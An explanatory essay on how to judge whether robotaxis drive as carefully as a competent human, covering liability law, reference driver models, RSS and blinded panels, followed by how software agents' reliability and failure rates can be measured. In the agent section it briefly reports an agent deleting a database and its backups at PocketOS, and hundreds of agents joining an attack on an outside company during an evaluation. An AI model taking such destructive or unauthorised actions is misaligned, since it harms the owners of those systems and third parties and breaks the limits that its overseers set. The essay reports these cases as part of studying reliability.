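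According to Tsipursky's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), the United States has no federal standard for how an automated car must drive, though NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first such standards. Meanwhile, regulators act on particular kinds of conduct. According to NHTSA, Waymo recalled software in June 2026 that might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. On November 17, California ordered the company off the state's freeways after more encounters with construction zones, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

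### Judging rates or judging conduct

In a hypothetical city, human drivers seriously injure 100 people a year. A fleet of self-driving cars replaces them and seriously injures 20. Fifteen of those injuries come from ordinary crashes, and five from mistakes no competent human would make, such as stopping for a school bus and then driving into the children. Lawyers and safety engineers disagree about how to treat such a fleet.

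People who judge by overall risk would approve the fleet, because it spares 80 people a year and each year of delay to remove the last five injuries would cause far more injuries than it prevented. This argument is strong if the only choice is between the whole fleet and no fleet, but weaker if engineers can prevent the five injuries by keeping the cars away from school buses. The total also doesn't show who gets hurt. If the 80 people spared are mostly drunk drivers and their passengers, and the five are children, the machines have moved some of the risk onto people who did nothing to create it. Koopman and Widen therefore reject a single measure of net risk. They want a machine to have lower overall risk than human drivers in comparable conditions, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and avoid driving negligently.

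*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a legal category, the "computer driver", for deciding who pays after a crash. A court would compare what the car did with what an attentive, unimpaired human would have done in similar circumstances. In the imagined city, the company would be liable for the five strange injuries and for any of the other 15 that such a driver would have avoided. The 80 injuries its cars prevented would be no defence, just as a surgeon who has saved many patients is still liable for operating on the wrong leg.

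This approach spares the injured person from having to explain what went wrong inside the software. But negligence law compensates people only after they have been hurt. The 24 bus passes in Austin injured nobody, so they would have led to tickets and perhaps a recall, but not to damages. A fixed human standard also puts no pressure on a company to prevent crashes that a machine could easily avoid but a person could not.

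One proposal would raise the legal standard as machines improve. A supplier would normally face strict liability, which means paying for the harm its machine causes even if nobody was careless. If the supplier could show that its machine was safer than a reasonable person, it would be liable only for negligence, and the court would examine what the machine did instead of how it was designed. That would reward companies for replacing dangerous human drivers. Once machines were clearly safer than people, courts would judge people against them too, so a human driver could be negligent for failing to brake as quickly as a computer.

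The fleet in the example would qualify for the easier rule because of its good average, and a court would then look at the five strange injuries one by one. The company would lose all five cases if the court compared its software with a careful human, but it could win them if the comparison were with other machines and its competitors' software had the same weakness. That is possible when companies train their software in similar ways. A rising standard therefore needs to require machines to do at least as well as a careful human. It would also be hard on people who cannot afford an automated car and cannot react in 0.2 seconds.

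Product defect law concerns the company's decisions. In much of the United States, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This test fits the school bus case well because the error came from one software release sent to thousands of cars, and Waymo had a replacement within weeks. The five strange injuries would probably be attributed to a defect if a similar repair was available. The law is also ready to use. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

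It is hard to prove that another design would have been better, because the injured person needs experts who can examine the software and rule out that the change would have caused other crashes. Few people would pay for that after a minor collision. Partly for this reason, Koopman's *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) argues that product liability should keep its usual role and negligence should cover everyday road mishaps.

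Overall risk is the better guide to whether a city should have the fleet, because refusing it would leave 80 more people injured each year. But it is a poor guide to what the company owes the other 20, or to whether the cars should keep driving near school buses before a repair has been shown to work. Those decisions depend on judging what a careful driver would have done, and people who watch the same video can disagree about that.

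## How reasonableness can be measured

Engineers can reduce that disagreement by turning the careful driver into a set of equations, called a reference driver model. They put the simulated driver in the situation that the machine faced. If the simulated driver avoids a collision that the machine had, the machine fell short of the standard. The alternative is to keep human judges but not tell them whether a person or a machine made the decision.

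### The driver in UN Regulation 157

Examiners applying *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) need a way to tell which collisions a careful and competent human could have prevented. An annex to the regulation offers two models as guidance. Both cover another car cutting in, the car ahead changing lanes to reveal something slower, and the car ahead braking suddenly.

One of the models can only brake at full strength. When another car cuts in, the model does not respond until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of the lane it is leaving. The model then takes 0.4 seconds to detect the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, if a collision is less than two seconds away. Braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

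Suppose the car cutting in is 10 metres a second slower. During the delay of 1.15 seconds, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres. Braking fully to match the slower car's speed uses another 10²/(2 × 7.6), or 6.6 metres, for a total of about 18 metres. Because the brakes take time to reach full force, the total rises to 21 metres. If the gap is shorter than that when the delay starts, the reference driver crashes too, and the collision counts as unpreventable. An automated car with the same brakes and a delay of 0.2 seconds would need only about 11.5 metres. The regulation's drafters expected machines to prevent some collisions that people cannot.

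Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested whether this driver is as good as described. They took 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. They reconstructed each event and replaced the volunteer's braking with the model's response. The model crashed three times. Without any braking there would have been 24 crashes, so the model failed in one in eight of the cases where braking was needed to avoid a crash. When it braked, it usually did so later than the volunteer, by a median of half a second.

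Two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think that as a group they were average drivers or worse. The sample favours them in one way, because it leaves out drivers who crashed, but only three of the 685 events it was drawn from were crashes. A model of a careful and competent driver should have done better than these people, but it did worse.

The likely fault is the fixed delay. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide that drifts sideways at half a metre a second has barely crossed the line when the model brakes. At two metres a second, the whole car is over the line by then. A person would respond sooner to the faster movement, and in all three crashes the other car had moved across quickly. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the values came from emergency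 braking experiments with trained drivers, which is a reasonable source.

The annex's other model predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross and brakes gently or hard according to the risk. It had no crashes in the same 38 events, but it braked earlier than the volunteers in 28 of them, and once for a car two lanes away. It brakes early because its formulas respond to even slight sideways drift. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour), 100 metres behind a car doing 20 metres a second in the next lane, with 1.7 metres between them sideways. The model starts to brake if the slower car drifts towards the automated car's lane at only 0.16 metres a second, which drivers routinely do without changing lane.

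The braking model therefore sets too low a standard, because a system can match it and still be worse than ordinary drivers. The anticipating model can set too high a standard. It may avoid a sudden cut-in because it had already slowed for a harmless wobble, and an examiner would then blame the automated car for a crash that no human would have prevented.

UN negotiators adopted their general regulation on automated driving in June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that it too requires cars to at least match a competent human driver, but it is less specific about how to show this. Under a proposed change to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard, and examiners would not presume that any one approach is better. This avoids writing a flawed driver model into law, but it lets a company choose the model its car is compared with.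 Examiners should at least ask for that model, and for evidence that it was validated against real near-crashes, before they see the car's results.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's NIEON model (non-impaired, eyes on conflict) simulates a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. The simulated driver's reaction time varies with the situation, because it responds when events differ enough from what a driver would expect. It can steer as well as brake. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022) that no human is always this attentive.

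The NIEON model was tested on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, that Waymo had already used to test its own software. In 16 of the reconstructions, another road user did something unexpected and Waymo's car needed to brake or swerve urgently. Waymo's software avoided 12 of these 16 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

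A difference of two collisions out of 16 could easily be due to chance. The injury figures are more informative: 16% of the risk remained with NIEON, more than twice the 7% that remained with the software. They also suggest that most of the danger on these roads comes from drivers who are drunk or not looking, because a sober, attentive driver with ordinary human reactions would have removed most of it. Waymo built both the software and the model, so a replication by outsiders would be more useful than a larger sample.

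The comparison covers only what happens once an emergency begins. NIEON starts from the position and speed that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison cannot show whether the car was driving too fast beforehand. This matters in the Santa Monica case, in which a Waymo hit a child outside a school. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the impact speed as under 6 miles an hour and says that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman replies that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier because of the school drop-off, or taken another route.

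Both could be right. The car was going 17 miles an hour. If a human driver at that speed took one second to react, braked firmly and still hit the child at 14 miles an hour, the driver must have first seen her about 29 feet ahead. At 13 miles an hour, the same driver would have stopped before reaching her. Driving 4 miles an hour slower would therefore have helped more than the machine's faster reaction did.

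Whether a careful driver would have been going that slowly is a matter of judgement. The speed limit was 25 miles an hour, but NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash only about 40 feet beyond a stretch with a limit of 15. It happened at about 8:30 in the morning, beside a queue of five vehicles, and the child had just got out of one of them. Waymo's model uses the speed of 17 miles an hour as a fixed input, so its result of 14 miles an hour does not address Koopman's point.

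Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor, ReD, which it says can also represent how a driver anticipates and avoids risks. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. The simulated driver predicts what other road users may do, builds up "surprise" as events turn out badly for its current plan, and makes a new plan when the surprise passes a threshold. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses the centre line, then tested it with the same settings on a car that pulls out at an intersection.

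In one version of the oncoming-car test, the other vehicle heads straight for the driver and leaves no obvious way out. Most people crashed when they faced this in a driving simulator, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. The 82% version describes people better, but if it were the standard, an autonomous system would be excused for many crashes that it would be faulted for under the 52% version. Somebody therefore has to decide how capable the reference driver should be, and can't settle that by choosing the most realistic model. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least see how much such settings matter.

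### Safe distances and learned drivers

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, does without an imaginary human. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in 2017 at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems. It consists of rules for staying out of situations in which a crash is unavoidable. For a car following another, the rule is a minimum distance:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2c.

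Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time *ρ* to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than *c*. If these assumptions hold, the car behind can always stop in time.

An examiner can check this at every moment of a drive, without waiting for an emergency. RSS also has a rule for places with limited visibility. The car's speed in Santa Monica could itself have broken that rule, depending on how fast one assumes a child might run out.

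The required following distance depends heavily on such assumptions. Take two cars at 25 metres a second (56 miles an hour), with a response time of one second, a = 2 and c = 8. If the car behind can count on braking at 4 metres per second squared, it must stay 78 metres back. If it can count on braking at 6, it needs only 48 metres. The longer distance is safer in principle, but in heavy traffic other drivers will keep moving into the gap. RSS replaces a vague argument about care with a precise one about a few numbers, which regulators still have to choose.

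In *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Wang and Shum (February 2026) object that RSS and the braking model from Regulation 157 are both rule-based and cover encounters between only one to three road users. They propose learning the reference driver from data instead, and have drone recordings of more than 7.5 million trajectories from junctions, slip roads, roundabouts and other places. A model trained on these would describe the range of human behaviour in a given situation, so a developer could check whether a car's braking falls within, say, the middle 90%. The model would cover comfort, travel time and energy use as well as safety.

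This plan has no results yet. Recordings show how people drive, which may not be reasonable. If nine drivers in ten pass parked cars near a school at 25 miles an hour or more, the careful one at 15 will look like an outlier. Drone footage won't show which drivers are sober or looking at the road, and it will include very few crashes. The data would be valuable for checking that a reference driver isn't absurd, but someone must still choose which recorded drivers to imitate.

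These methods also all deal mainly with collisions. Reddy and colleagues want to score automated cars on ten qualities, including patience, anticipation and "roadmanship", with a separate threshold for each kind of behaviour. They would take the thresholds from data on optimal driving, which assumes that someone has already identified which driving is optimal.

### Judging without knowing who acted

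The idea of having people compare a machine's conduct with a human's predates driverless taxis. In Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, a questioner converses with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000), in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, considered a moral version. They thought conversation was the wrong thing to test, because a machine might talk well about morality and behave badly. They suggested giving the judge pairs of descriptions of real actions, one action taken by a human and the other by a machine, with everything that identifies the agent removed.

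Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that asking judges to identify the machine is also a mistake, since judges might recognize it because it behaves better than people. In their comparative moral Turing test, the judge instead says which of the two acted less morally. The machine passes if judges do not pick it significantly more often than the human. Allen, Varner and Zinser acknowledged that a machine could pass despite occasionally doing something dreadful, by behaving better elsewhere, and that human conduct may be too low a standard.

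Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the Moral Turing Test*, reject tests based on imitation, arguing that such tests reward deception, can pass a system that reasons poorly, and let a machine do worse than it could. They would instead have engineers verify that the system reaches its decisions by a transparent process that reliably produces good conduct.

The charge about deception is much weaker if judges assess the action and nobody rewards the machine for seeming human. The other two are harder to answer. A car may stop for a school bus because it recognises the bus or because of a shadow on the road, and a judge who sees it stop cannot tell which. Testing many different buses helps, but no panel can solve the problem of new situations. On capability, a judge who doesn't know that the driver was a machine cannot hold it to a higher standard than a person. A blinded comparison can therefore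 support the claim that a machine acts no worse than competent people, but it cannot show that the machine is as careful as it should be. Large learned models are hard to verify, so for now the choice is often between judging conduct and having no test at all.

Aharoni and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the comparative test in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*. They showed 299 American adults pairs of short written judgements of moral and other transgressions, one by a person and one by the language model GPT-4. Without knowing the source, people rated the model's judgements higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. When then asked which judgement was the model's, they guessed correctly more often than chance, possibly because the model's judgements were better, as Allen, Varner and Zinser had expected. But the study compared written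 opinions about what others had done, which is very different from deciding what to do in traffic.

### How to run such a panel

A study of a robotaxi's decisions would begin by choosing cases. If the company picks them, the result can't be trusted, so outsiders should draw them at random from the complete log, within categories fixed in advance. Because most driving is uneventful, a purely random sample would mostly show cars staying in their lanes. The organisers can include more of the difficult moments, such as merges, blocked lanes and children near the road, and correct for this when they calculate overall rates.

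The human decisions should come from the same kinds of situation as the machine's, and from drivers who meet the standard in question. One source is dashboard cameras in professional drivers' cars. Researchers can also recreate the machine's situations in a simulator and put people in them, which matches the cases exactly but may make the people unusually alert.

Blinding the judges to whether a human or a computer was driving takes work. A robotaxi's own video shows its viewpoint and sensors, and very steady steering could reveal a computer. Redrawing every case as a plain animation removes most of these clues, but it also removes some relevant details, such as where a pedestrian was looking. The judges should guess at the end who was driving. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed and the organisers have to report this.

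Anyone measuring reasonableness must also hide from the raters how each case ended. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports a well-known experiment in which people read about a surgeon's decision to operate, including the 8% risk of death. They rated the decision as worse if the patient died, although the surgeon had known the same things in both versions.

Experts also judge a decision more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases of patients who had been harmed (*Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, 1991). Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care "appropriate" was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. For driving, the animation should therefore stop after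 the decision and before any contact, so that judges see the car keep its speed past the parked vehicles but don't see whether a child steps out.

The judges need a question that they can answer, such as whether a careful and competent driver could have acted this way. At least three should answer it for each case, independently. Simple agreement between them can mislead. If two judges each accept 95% of decisions, they will agree 90.5% of the time even if they judge at random. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

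κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Judges who agree on 92% of these cases have a kappa of 0.16, which means they agree hardly more often than they would by chance. When agreement is this close to chance, the organisers should rewrite the question or retrain the judges before they compare anything.

To show that the machine is "no worse", they also have to say beforehand how much worse would still be acceptable. Suppose judges find 5% of the human decisions unreasonable, and the margin is two percentage points. If the machine's true rate is also 5%, the number of cases needed from each side, for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, is

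n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02²,

or about 1,470. With three judges and two minutes a case, that is nearly 300 hours of judging, which a regulator could afford. Halving the margin multiplies the work by four. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so 1,470 similar merges by one software version would not be enough.

Careless judges make it easier for a bad machine to pass. Suppose that 5% of the human decisions and 10% of the machine's are unreasonable, but the judges notice only 30% of them. They will report 1.5% and 3%, a difference that fits inside the margin. The effect is the opposite in a drug trial, where sloppy measurement usually hurts the company trying to show a benefit. To guard against careless judging, the organisers should mix in decisions that are known to be bad and throw out the results if the judges miss too many.

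Even a good panel's judgments provide little information about rare disasters. By the 3/p rule, to show that a machine makes an indefensible decision less than once in 10,000, the panel would have to judge about 30,000 decisions and find none indefensible. Crash counts and targeted tests are better suited to assessing such rare failures.

### Whether people judge machines more harshly

Organisers need to hide from the judges whether a machine or a human acted, because experiments suggest that people judge the two by different standards, although neither is always judged more harshly. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, asked people about a runaway mining train that would kill four workers unless someone diverted it towards one. People expected a robot to divert the train more than they expected a human to, and they blamed the robot more if it didn't.

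*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo et al., 2021) compared people's reactions to human and machine versions of dozens of scenarios. Participants tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by the results, and were harder on machines in accidents that caused physical harm. But *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) found that participants blamed the machine less than the human when the two shared control of a car and both made an error.

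These studies mostly asked members of the public to judge short written stories, and experts who watch real cases may be less biased. But the bias changes direction with the situation, so no single correction can remove it afterwards. It is safer to hide from the judges whether the driver was a human or a machine. Hiding this matters most for accidents, where people seem to judge machines by results and already give outcomes too much weight when judging anyone.

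### Blinded comparisons in medicine and office work

Medicine is further ahead with such studies than driving. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google (2025) had actors play patients in 159 cases. The actors consulted either a language model called AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, without knowing which. Specialist doctors rated AMIE's consultations higher on 30 of 32 measures. Text chat suits a language model better than a doctor who is used to seeing patients, so the result may overstate AMIE's advantage. No patient was actually ill, so the study could not show what AMIE or the doctors would have missed in practice.

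OpenAI used the same principle for office work in *GDPval* (2025). Experienced professionals from 44 occupations compared finished work, such as legal briefs and engineering plans, without being told whether a model or another professional had produced it. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2. Two experts who graded the same work agreed only about 71% of the time.

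Both studies show that blinded panels are practical and that machines can do well in them. But the panels mostly judged which piece of work was better, and whether a system can be trusted without supervision depends on how bad its worst work is. A model that writes the better report nine times and invents a figure the tenth time would easily win such a comparison. A panel meant to inform a decision about supervision should therefore judge whether each piece of work is acceptable, and report the unacceptable ones separately, with their severity.

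### When competent people disagree

Suppose a cyclist rides slowly along a narrow road with a solid centre line. Some careful drivers stay behind the cyclist for a mile, while others cross the line when the road ahead is clear. Comparison with a reference driver model doesn't show which choice is more reasonable, because neither leads to a collision, and RSS allows both if the distances are right. Members of a panel will disagree about which is reasonable, and the balance of opinion may differ between countries. This is one reason the proposed UN guidance asks manufacturers to take national differences into account.

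Judging reasonableness by majority vote would be a mistake. If 55% of judges would wait, a machine that overtakes has not acted unreasonably, and it would be odd to penalise it as if it had run a red light. English courts have faced the same problem with doctors. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors disagree. The courts added in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis.

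A panel could work in a similar way. A decision would fail only if nearly all the judges rejected it, say nine in ten, and the organisers would publish contested decisions without marking them right or wrong. This test would be more lenient, and a machine could pass by always taking the boldest option that a few judges accept. The organisers could detect this by comparing how often the machine's decisions and those of human drivers are contested. Neither equations nor panels can settle the contested decisions, so a regulator that wants cars to wait behind the cyclist will have to write a rule.

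## Software agents, whose work has no standard unit

A regulator can state a robotaxi's record in miles and compare it with the record of human drivers on the same streets. General-purpose software agents have no comparable unit. In one week an agent may correct a spelling mistake, book a flight, rewrite part of a payment system and answer 300 customers. A record of 10,000 tasks without a serious failure means little unless one knows what the tasks were and what the agent could have broken while doing them.

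### What counts as one trial

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses "task" to mean a coherent piece of work that people cannot easily divide among themselves. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. This definition makes tasks countable, but they can still differ greatly in size.

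Success depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a trained model. At these rates, the agents would succeed 74% of the time if nine tenths of a team's work were checks and the rest inference coding, but 30% of the time if the proportions were reversed.

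Stakes vary even more than difficulty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A company worried about permanent damage could therefore count irreversible actions instead of tasks. By the 3/p rule, it would need 3,000 irreversible actions without a serious failure to show that at most one in 1,000 goes badly wrong. At the 0.8% rate, an agent would take about 375,000 actions of all kinds to reach 3,000 irreversible ones. Whether an action is irreversible also depends on the surrounding system, since a deleted database can be restored only if a backup survives, and at PocketOS the agent deleted the backups too.

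Whatever unit is chosen, developers replace models before anyone can observe many units of work. Between February 4 and April 10, 2026, METR published measurements of three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 was soon awaiting measurement. If a company keeps a model for four months and each copy does 50 jobs every working day, one copy completes about 4,250 jobs. Even if none fails, that record can rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,400. It would take about 870 copies to complete the 3.7 million failure-free jobs needed to show that the risk of a ruinous failure is below 1% a year. When the next model arrives, the company can rely on the old record only to the extent that it can argue the new model is no worse.

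### Copies of one model

METR's results suggest that running many copies of an agent would not solve the problem, because the runs are not independent trials. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks and failed every time at another third. The result varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

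A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information this loses:

effective number of trials = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs of each task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time at the tasks with varying results, ρ was about two thirds. A million runs, with 1,000 for each of 1,000 tasks, would then estimate the agent's success rate only as precisely as 1,500 independent trials. The tasks METR used here were near the limit of what GPT-5 could do, and the correlation for rare disasters could be higher or lower.

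Copies can also fail together because they all meet the same problem at once. Suppose a widely used web service returns a misleading error message about once every two years, and every copy of an agent responds by deleting data. A fleet doing a million jobs a day would have a 78% chance of getting through its first six months without a failure. If it did, its 180 million clean jobs would be evidence about only six months of possible errors. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined the same attack on an outside company, and treating their behaviour as hundreds of independent trials would be a mistake.

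### From time horizons to failure rates

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. It does not describe how long the agent can run, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

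An agent that finishes a 27-hour task half the time is extremely useful to someone who will check the result, but a company that wants to leave it alone needs a much higher success rate. The simplest way to estimate how short the tasks would have to be is to assume that each hour of human work carries the same chance of failure. The chance of success on a task of t hours is then

0.5^(t/27).

Setting the success rate to 0.99 gives t = 27 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 0.39 hours. On this model, the agent would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes or less.

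METR also publishes 80% horizons, which can be used to check the model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured GPT-5's horizons as two hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. With a constant chance of failure per hour, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes, so GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than the simple model predicts. METR fits a different curve, in which the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time task length doubles. The table applies both models to a 27-hour horizon. Its second column assumes that the newest agents' success rate falls as gradually with task length as GPT-5's did.

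| Success rate | Constant chance of failure per hour | Curve shaped like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

If the doubling continues at the same pace and the curves keep their shape, the 99% horizon will reach an eight-hour working day in about 16 months based on the first column and 23 months based on the second.

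The constant-failure model is probably inaccurate because a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. If one in 20 short tasks requires something the agent cannot do, its success rate on short tasks cannot exceed 95%, however short they are. In the model, every mistake is also final, but an agent that tests its own code can correct many of its mistakes.

The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were about as hard for the AI as 30-minute tasks. Both of the table's 99% horizons are in that range. If the same holds for the newest models and tasks, a company would gain little reliability by giving an agent six-minute jobs instead of 23-minute ones.

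The human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but would barely affect the doubling time. That error alone could put the 23-minute figure anywhere between 10 and 54 minutes.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would be sensitive to faulty tasks. If 1% of the tasks have a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. Faults are common enough to matter, since an outside check of one customer service benchmark found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks.

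METR's tests record whether the agent completed the task, not what damage it did when it failed, so even an accurate 99% horizon would not measure how often the agent causes harm.

### Results on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR warns that most paid work is messier. The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary employment, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

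A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is very fast, but a client who accepted all of the best agent's work unchecked would still get substandard work on nearly six projects in ten. Most such failures are easy to contain, because a bad design or video does little damage until somebody uses it. The client can inspect the finished work instead of watching the agent produce it. An agent that changes live systems as it works can do damage before anyone has a chance to inspect the result.

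Other tests on real work also give lower results than METR's. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Agents inside OpenAI completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen. If their chance of failure per minute were constant, their 80% horizon would be between 35 and 70 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reconstructs much shorter horizons from company data. Horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which implies that the reconstructed horizons were about 12 and nine minutes. These are one commentator's estimates, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible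 for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But the estimates agree with the GPT-5 result that giving an agent shorter tasks improves its reliability less than the simple model predicts.

### Consistency, warning signs and damage

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how far a company can trust them. Suppose one always succeeds at the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 40, while another has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task. The company can find out which 60 tasks the first agent can do and let it do those unsupervised. The second agent has no tasks that are safe to leave to it, and its chance of doing any given task correctly five times in a row is 8%.

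*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences separately from accuracy. The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail.

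Their measure of consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The first agent in the example scores 1 and the second 0.04. Real models scored low, and those that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. Consistency does have a cost for anyone collecting a track record, because all copies of a perfectly consistent agent fail at the same tasks.

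The agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. This is a problem for anyone relying on a test, because customers will not phrase their requests as the tester did.

Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was. Newer models' stated confidence matched their overall success rate better than older models' did, but they were less dependable at giving lower confidence to the tasks they had got wrong. On the general assistant tasks, this ability had not clearly improved, and in some of the latest models it had worsened.

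That second ability matters more for unsupervised work. Suppose an agent fails ten jobs in 100 and hands the 20 it is least sure of to a person. If those 20 include eight of the failures, the agent gets only two of the remaining 80 wrong, or 2.5%. If its confidence is unrelated to which jobs it fails, the person will receive about two of the failures, and the agent will still get about 10% of the rest wrong.

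Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and confidence into one score, which rose only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose substantially. The score's gains were moderate in customer service and close to zero on the general tasks. The researchers used one software setup for each benchmark, and their study predates the strongest current models, so it cannot show whether the same pattern holds for them.

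The researchers kept damage out of the combined score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. In customer service, newer models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were minor. The commonest was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The separate safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations),

with a severity of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a minor violation in four tasks out of 100 therefore gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a severe violation in one task out of 100. A business would much rather have the first agent if the severe violation could be the loss of its customer database. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a common pattern in agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. It recommends examining everything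 an agent did during a task and not only the final result, since an agent can reach the right answer after doing something dangerous on the way.

A test of this size cannot establish that severe failures are rare. Even if an agent makes five attempts at each of 26 tasks without a violation, its true violation rate could still be 2% if the attempts are independent, or 11% if all attempts at the same task have the same outcome.

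### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

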